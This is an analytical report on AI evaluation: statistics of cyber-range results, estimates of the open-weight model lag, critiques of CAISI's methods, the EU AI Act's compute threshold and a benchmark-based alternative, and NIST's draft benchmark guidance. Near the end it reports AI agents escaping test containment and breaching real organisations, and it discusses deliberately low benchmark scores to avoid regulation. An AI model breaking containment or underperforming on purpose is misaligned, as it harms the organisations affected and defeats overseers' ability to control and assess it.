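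The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a success rate from a small number of attempts. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. If it succeeds in six of ten, the plausible range is 31% to 83%.

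The intervals overlap a great deal, but overlapping intervals can still hide a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. If both checkpoints were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the earlier checkpoint would have three or fewer of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance alone. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better.

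AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85 a run in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and at that price the 84 runs for two checkpoints would cost about $7,000. Mythos Preview may cost more per run, but a government could afford to make this comparison much more precise.

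The later checkpoint also improved on a second range, "Cooling Tower", completing it in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. AISI concludes that its capability estimates can change with a newer version of a model, even without a new release. Citations of "Mythos Preview" results therefore need to specify the checkpoint.

The same formula gives a Wilson interval of 61% to 100% for six successes on six tasks, assuming the tasks are a random sample of long cyber tasks. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't establish that a model is 80% reliable at that length. The simpler textbook formula would give a margin of zero here, which is why statisticians prefer Wilson's for small samples.

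### Estimates of the open-weight lag

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch's version of the index for cyber tasks to compare the closed models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

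AISI's estimate also covers only cyber capability. It gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks and ten attempts at a cyber range called "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On the range, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore reports a lag of four to seven months.

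CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was closest to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cyber. CAISI did not convert these matches into months of lag, but the models' release dates imply the lags in the table.

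| Estimate | Model | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open-weight models, on average | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Leading open-weight models, on average | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
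| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates also differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch found that it had grown slightly. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a newsletter about open models, describes CAISI's May chart as showing a widening gap.

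### Why the answers differ

The choice of test tasks can change a model's estimated lag by many months. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a set of school mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Kimi scored 40.0%, below both GPT-5 (73.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (46.9%), which was released more than five months before Kimi. By these scores, Kimi was level with the American models in mathematics and more than five months behind in cyber, though CAISI did not give a lag in months.

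The measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, because a lag is the difference between two release dates and there may be no closed model at exactly the same level as the open one. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6 points. GPT-5 (150.0), Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (152.6) are all within two points of it, but they came out eight, five and two months earlier, respectively. Kimi K2.6's interval, from 148.4 to 159.3 points, also includes GPT-5.5. However, the intervals for different models probably share much of their error, so the ranking is likely to be more reliable than the intervals suggest.

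AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag leaves out one unfavourable result, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the cyber range "The Last Ones". Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been among the best models at cyber tasks even when it was new, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must be longer than seven months. AISI reports the result in the body of its post and treats cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

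The same gap can look larger in index points than in months. Edwards and Emberson equate the four-month lag with 8 index points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Closed models advance in jumps, so a closed model may have passed an open model's current score only recently and still be far ahead of it.

The index also changes. In October, Epoch compared a gap of about 7 points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in the table published with the newer estimate, those two models are 2.7 points apart. Epoch probably re-estimated the scores after adding new results, which would mean the 7 points from October and the 8 points from May are not on quite the same scale.

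Epoch and AISI compare open models with closed ones, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons largely overlap because the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps the weights of its Qwen3-Max private and OpenAI has released those of gpt-oss. CAISI's comparison is more relevant to export controls, and the comparison of open and closed models is more relevant to decisions about releasing weights.

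All of these estimates measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, but defenders need to know when open models will match today's closed ones. AISI infers from its result that defenders have a short window to prepare, but it warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If that jump is hard to repeat, the window could be much longer than seven months.

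### CAISI's method and its critics

Like Epoch, CAISI combines benchmarks with item response theory, the method that one of the forum reanalyses applied to METR's data. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then converts the abilities into a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, these scores imply a success rate of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

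This method can compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that a single ability explains all the results. DeepSeek's scores fit that assumption poorly.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |
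| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | 96–97% | 92–95% |

Brand and Lambert argue that the first three benchmarks explain DeepSeek's low rating, and that each has a problem. CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on DeepSeek and estimated the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own private benchmark. CAISI calculated ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the official leaderboard. CAISI had disclosed all three facts in its report.

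The weighting supports the critics. CAISI gives equal weight to its five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. If the weight is divided among only the nine benchmarks on which DeepSeek was tested, the first three account for half of it, because one is the only cyber test and another is the only test of abstract reasoning. PortBench is also imprecise. The error that CAISI later published implies a margin of about 11 points either way on DeepSeek's score.

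CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to any suspicion that it picked tests to make DeepSeek look bad. But this doesn't settle whether CAISI's benchmarks represent general ability better than the ones DeepSeek chose for its own report, on which DeepSeek appeared to be only about two months behind. The choice between the two sets changes the estimated lag by six months. By comparison, CAISI's 28-point margin of error for DeepSeek's rating is equivalent to only about half a month at the pace at which OpenAI's models improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

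Brand and Lambert also object to CAISI's simple scaffold, which lets a model run commands in a loop with a fixed token limit. Developers train their models to work in tools such as Claude Code, and the two critics want tests to use the tools and prompts that each model works best with. It is uncertain how much this would change the lag, since better tools would help closed models too, and METR found no significant difference when it compared its scaffolds with the developers' tools. Brand thinks open models are close behind, while Lambert thinks closed models lead by more.

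Prompts can affect test scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai when it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It checked its choice of reference models by running all 96 of its narrow tasks with 20 times as many tokens, and the same closed models remained the closest matches.

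Other researchers question the statistics and the data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark results often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. CAISI's chart from May has only 35 models, whereas a school test may have thousands of pupils. The AI researcher Håvard Tveit Ihle notes that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results come from a different setting than other published results, and that very few benchmarks have comparable scores for both open and closed models over a long period.

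CAISI is not known to have replied publicly to Brand and Lambert, but its report on GLM-5.2 two months later differs in ways relevant to their criticism. The report leaves ARC-AGI-2 out of its results, adds a public cyber benchmark, and gives an error estimate for almost every score. The lags of eight months for DeepSeek and six for GLM-5.2 therefore come from different sets of tests. CAISI used SWE-bench Verified in both reports, although OpenAI had abandoned it in February because of faulty tasks and contamination.

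CAISI has found at least one fault in its own tests. Someone had accidentally left the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, and models came across it.

### What outsiders can repeat

Open-weight models are unusually easy to retest because anyone with enough computing power can run the same model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and published the settings and numerical precision it used. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark scores to check that its installation worked. The security company Irregular also ran the model itself, as it describes in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but it used its own tasks, so its results can't be used to confirm or correct CAISI's scores.

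An outsider could repeat CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 on public benchmarks such as GPQA, but not on PortBench. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its statistical method. Its July report includes an appendix on the method. But CAISI publishes only one score for each model on each benchmark, so outsiders can't refit its estimates of the models' abilities, which would require the results on individual tasks.

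The closed models are a bigger obstacle to reproducing the comparison. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The public versions have these safeguards, so an outsider who tested them might get lower scores and conclude that the gap between closed and open-weight models was smaller than CAISI found. Even with every task, an outsider could reproduce only the open-weight models' scores.

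AISI publishes less detail. Its posts contain charts, averages, the number of tasks at each difficulty level and a frank account of limitations, but not the tasks or the results of individual runs. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the report's results, which cover more than 30 models, as aggregated. AISI has good reasons to keep cyber tasks private, including the risks of contamination and misuse. But its Inspect toolkit for running evaluations is public, CAISI uses it, and in June 2026 AISI announced that it was releasing more of its research code.

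Another government institute with access to the tasks and the models could check the results more thoroughly. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The hosting arrangements allowed only a few tests. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished one of its ten attempts, which gives a Wilson interval of 2% to 40% for its completion rate. The average number of steps is more informative because it includes partial progress from all ten attempts.

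The institutes also gave Kimi K3 an overall cyber rating, but it relies on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. They acknowledge that the rating is less certain than those of other models.

The joint test provides a small check on CAISI's earlier work. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4% in CAISI's own report from the same month, with a standard error of 0.9 points. If the newer score has a similar error, the difference is about twice what chance would typically produce. The joint assessment doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a change of settings. The difference is too small to affect the ranking, since Kimi K3 scored 32%.

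AISI and CAISI had also tested GLM-5.2 separately, and both institutes found it level with Opus 4.6, AISI on its narrow tasks and CAISI on its cyber benchmarks. Agreement between results from different tasks is better evidence than a joint test in which both institutes use the same tasks. This agreement supports a lag of about four months on short cyber tasks, but not on long attacks or in other fields.

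### How others use the lag

CAISI's evaluations are part of a political programme. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also sets rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This fairly described some of the results, such as those on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40.0%. But their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, were nearly the same, at 89.8% and 89.0%.

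News reports can omit the limits of an estimate even when the institute states them clearly. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber from its estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Semafor's headline, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), omits the restriction to cyber, although the article's first sentence includes it.

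The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* discusses whether export controls are slowing Chinese developers. It cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trail by three to six months, and suggests the gap could grow to nine. It also attributes to Epoch a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Those numbers match Barry's estimate, which covers only cyber capability and measures how long ago the best closed models were at GLM-5.3's level. The Mozilla and Epoch figures may therefore differ because they measure different things, and comparing them can't show that export controls have widened the gap.

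## The EU's compute threshold and a proposed benchmark-based test

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". These companies must, for example, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), a breach can cost €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

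A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act contains no test for these capabilities and instead presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still has that number.

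The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In doing so, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users.

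A fixed compute threshold fits the legal definition badly. The most advanced models improve every few months, so the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" keeps rising, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it.

### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For each token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice as much work to calculate how each parameter should change, which makes six operations in total.

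Meta reported that its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or almost four times the threshold. Training passed 10²⁵ FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With the 14.8 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reported, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Using the full parameter count by mistake would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold.

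The formula also leaves out some work that the law includes. Under *Recital 111* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, training compute covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. If a company trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the training run takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If an older model of 400 billion parameters generated two trillion of those tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so counting the synthetic data generation moves the new model over the 10²⁵ threshold.

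Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. The model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the attempts that score well or on comparisons between attempts. Generating the attempts takes compute even if the developer discards most of them, so the number of tokens in the final training data can greatly understate the compute used. Developers rarely publish how many attempts they generated.

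More compute also doesn't always mean a better model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older, weaker GPT-4.5. There is no known public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. This hardly affects their classification, since they are very likely above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the lack of an estimate matters for smaller, more efficient models near the threshold.

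The Commission depends on companies to report their own models. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will, and must include the information needed to show this. The Commission can designate a model that nobody has reported, but only after it learns that the model presents systemic risks.

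### A score from four benchmarks

Recital 111 calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published one possible method, by three outside experts. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmark scores into one number and compares it with a reference model's score. The proposal does not represent the Commission's position, and the Commission is not known to have adopted it.

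The three researchers first set criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be widely accepted, measure general abilities and be publicly available. It should also be affordable, which they suggest could mean at most $1,000 in model fees and three days of one person's work. Finally, it must not be saturated. They consider a benchmark saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

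They propose six benchmarks but use only four in their worked example:

- MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks

The other two are subsets of SWE-bench Verified and of MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering.

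They then put the four benchmark scores of 33 models on a common scale, subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores wouldn't dominate. Next they applied principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so this sum can serve as a measure of general ability.

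The resulting sum accounts for 69% of the variation in the table, and the next two components account for 18% and 6%. Nearly a third of the differences between models therefore don't fit on this single scale. Converted back to ordinary scores between 0 and 1, the formula is

score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

where M, G, L and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval.

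Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.732, 0.359, 0.452 and 0.829 on the four benchmarks, for a weighted total of about 0.51, or 0.52 with unrounded weights. The proposed threshold is 0.99, the total for the reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B therefore falls below the proposed threshold, although it is well above the law's compute threshold. Some other models are above the proposed threshold but below the compute threshold.

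| Model | Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? | Benchmark score | At least 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | 0.52 | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | about 8 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | 1.83 | Yes |

The compute estimates for the two Chinese models use their developers' published figures and the simple formula, so they leave out the compute used for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 appears to have reached a much higher score than Llama with less than a tenth of the compute. This supports the researchers' main argument for benchmarks, that compute doesn't reflect differences such as training data quality.

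The researchers suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Neither would one that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond and below 45% on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models would take the full set of tests. The researchers offer these percentages only as illustrations.

### The reference model and the borderline cases

Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If o1-preview were the reference model, only two would qualify. The choice of weights matters much less here, since a plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator and used GPT-4o only to illustrate the method as of February 2025. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic choices.

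A benchmark-based threshold would still require a political decision. The Act's definition refers to "the most advanced" models, and someone has to decide how many models that includes.

Models close to the reference model are also hard to classify. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94 and would have reached the threshold with three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions. The proposal includes no margin of error for such cases.

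The researchers tested how stable their ranking was by adding random noise to the scores and by leaving out benchmarks or models. They measured the changes with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Leaving out any one benchmark gave values from 0.91 to 0.93, so about 4% of model pairs changed order. For the largest amount of noise, they reported two different values, 0.72 and 0.82, apparently because of an editing mistake.

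They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, but a model's classification can change even when the ranking is stable. The smallest noise they tried had a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points on each benchmark. By their formula, noise of this size typically shifts a model's total by about 0.13, more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Mistral Large would cross a fixed threshold of 0.99 in about one in three such trials.

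The data contain larger errors. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, ranks third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. The researchers point this out and suspect there may be other cases. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is a likely one. The table lists it at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. The researchers filled in a few missing results statistically, which might explain that number.

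Such errors can affect every model's total, because the weights are calculated from the whole table. Four models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored below 25% on HumanEval. Without those four, the standard deviation of the HumanEval scores falls from 0.23 to 0.10, which would roughly double the benchmark's weight if the rest of the calculation stayed about the same. Doubling this weight alone would put Qwen2.5-72B below the threshold.

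Hobbhahn and colleagues call their example a proof of concept and write that a real version would need to be much more rigorous, so the errors are not a reason to reject the method. But they show that a regulator would have to publish the full table with the formula to let others check the results behind the weights.

### How quickly the benchmarks went out of date

The researchers already thought that, among their study's benchmarks, HumanEval was plausibly saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro might be close, while GPQA-diamond clearly wasn't saturated in February 2025. In their table, o3-mini scores 97.0% on HumanEval, which leaves about five of its 164 tasks unsolved.

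Newer results on the other benchmarks are also close together. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored about 90% on MMLU-Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored about 90% on GPQA-diamond. One percentage point on GPQA-diamond changes the combined score by only 0.03. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 17 points apart on ARC-AGI-2, which is not among the six proposed benchmarks.

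The study defines a benchmark as saturated when the best scores are within one point of 100%, and none of these benchmarks meets that definition. Even HumanEval falls short, with the three best models in the study's table scoring 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. The definition is too strict, because if a few percent of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, even a perfect model would score below 99%. The proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum to account for such errors, but someone would first have to find them, which took Epoch AI more than a year with FrontierMath.

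Under the formula, a model that scored 90% on all four benchmarks would total 3.9 and a perfect model would total 4.9, a smaller gap than the one between GPT-4o and o1-preview. The four benchmarks could still exclude weak models in 2026, but they would be a poor way to identify the most advanced ones.

Adding the two other benchmarks would help only partly. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and memorised solutions. The study proposes using only 50 of the benchmark's tasks to save money, but a score of 80% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

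Two of the proposal's aims also conflict. Public benchmarks let companies test their own models and outsiders repeat the tests, but they make contamination more likely. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid companies to train on the test questions and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to catch violations. They also suggest hidden test sets, which outsiders could not inspect for faults.

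A company might instead try to score low on purpose to avoid the extra duties. The proposal prescribes the instructions and settings for the question sets, which makes this harder. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the company's stated method, the regulator's result would count. The researchers also expect companies to protect their reputations, since customers look at the same benchmarks.

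The proposal addresses outdated benchmarks by calling for a review of the tests, the threshold and the instructions every six months. That may be difficult under the Act. The Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from the original law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months, so an update could be six months old before it applied.

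### Adding tests of harmful behaviour

General ability is an imperfect guide to danger, however it is measured. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a model below the frontier might still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. He proposes a "dual trigger" that would consider both general ability and results on safety benchmarks.

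All models would first take inexpensive ability tests and short tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a set level of ability, show warning signs or have uses in sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis would then take more demanding tests. These would cover cyberattacks, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The main obstacle is that many of the tests aren't ready. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity benchmarks fairly mature but describes those for manipulation and loss of control as at an early stage. Yet the first stage of his plan, which determines whether most models get any further scrutiny, relies on those two kinds of test. His main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which doesn't show whether a model would escape human control.

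He also notes that many safety benchmarks cover only narrow topics, and that some use questions written by language models, which can make the tests unreliable. Fixed questions may miss dangers that nobody anticipated, so he wants experts to keep probing the models by hand. His study is useful as a research plan, but it contains no formula or threshold that the Commission could apply today.

### Ways to correct a classification

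The compute threshold can include a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. The Act and related rules provide several ways to correct such errors, but by December 2026 the Commission was known to have used few of them.

| Way to correct an error | Who starts it | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal of the presumption | The provider | None known |
| Qualified alert about a model | The scientific panel | None known |
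| Delegated act to change the threshold or add benchmarks | The Commission | None known; still 10²⁵ FLOP in the text of July 2026 |
| External evaluation under the Code of Practice | The provider | The AI Office is working out standards for evaluators |
| Formal request for information | The Commission | Used since August 2026 |
| Evaluation by the Commission | The Commission | None known |

A provider that wants to rebut the classification must submit its argument with its notification. It must show that, exceptionally, its model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category. If the Commission has designated a model, its provider can request a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models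 with systemic risk, which would help outsiders notice a missing model.

The scientific panel can send the Commission a qualified alert about a model that the compute threshold has missed. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts. They took up their posts in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of that meeting doesn't mention any qualified alert, but the panel had already contributed to an investigation.

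That investigation followed incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had breached real organisations during security tests. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment. It also asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Some of the questions came from the panel. Euronews reported the investigation in October under the headline *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

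The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None of the known requests concerns whether a company calculated its training compute correctly.

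If the answers to such requests are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026 sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider turn off logging so that the provider can't watch the tests. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

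This is far more access than METR or the academic critics of benchmarks have had, and it would let the Commission repeat a company's tests with better elicitation. To check compute, the Commission could count a model's parameters from its weights, but it would need the company's records to find out how many tokens the model had trained on and how much text had come from other models.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban could exclude many of the people with the most experience testing frontier models.

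Under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act, providers are also supposed to involve external evaluators themselves. In July 2026, the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes the result as the AI Office's current view, which may change. External evaluations can reveal that a model already in the category was poorly tested, but they can't reveal that a provider wrongly left a model out.

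A workshop in January 2027 will discuss "embedded" evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's over a longer period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether these evaluators should see a provider's training data and the models it uses only internally, and when the provider may delay or redact their reports. The answers will affect how much anyone outside the Commission and the provider can learn from such an evaluation.

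Company insiders can report anonymously through the AI Office's whistleblower tool. This may be the most realistic way for the Office to learn that a company has understated its compute. Businesses that build on another company's model can complain through a separate channel. But according to Help Net Security, the Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. An academic who found a mistake in a company's compute estimate would have to persuade the scientific panel or the AI Office to look into it.

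## NIST's draft benchmark guidance and its public comments

On 30 January 2026, CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) and accepted public comments by email until 31 March. According to NIST's call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary. It is mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, whether at developers, organisations that use AI or outside evaluators.

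Government offices may also come to use such guidance. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed guidelines for federal agencies' own AI evaluations among the things it must publish. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that organisations increasingly use automated benchmarks when deciding which AI systems to buy and deploy.

### Nine practices in three stages

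CAISI divides the work of an evaluator into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

| Practice | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define objectives | States which capability the test should measure and how people will use the result |
| 1.2 Choose benchmarks | Documents what each benchmark measures, and whether it measures the capability directly or only stands in for it |
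| 2.1 Design the protocol | Sets the prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts |
| 2.2 Write the code | Turns the protocol into a program |
| 2.3 Run the test | Tracks the results and the settings behind them |
| 2.4 Debug | Looks for faults in the test and unexpected behaviour by the model |
| 3.1 Analyse | Calculates the uncertainty of the scores |
| 3.2 Share | Publishes details of the test, and considers releasing results for each item |
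| 3.3 Report qualified claims | Keeps the conclusions within what the benchmark can support |

The first and last practices both address a problem CAISI acknowledges elsewhere, that claims about an AI system's capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. An evaluator who has written down that a test covers school word problems, as GSM8K does, will find it harder to report the result as one about mathematics in general.

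Evaluators designing a protocol have to balance comparability between models, resemblance to real use, cost, and getting the best performance from each model. Using the same prompt for every model makes comparison simple, but the prompt may suit one model and handicap another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on CAISI's draft and offers a sensible compromise. Evaluators should always grade answers in the same way, but they may adapt the prompts to find out the most each model can do. Brand and Lambert's complaint about CAISI's simple scaffold concerned this choice.

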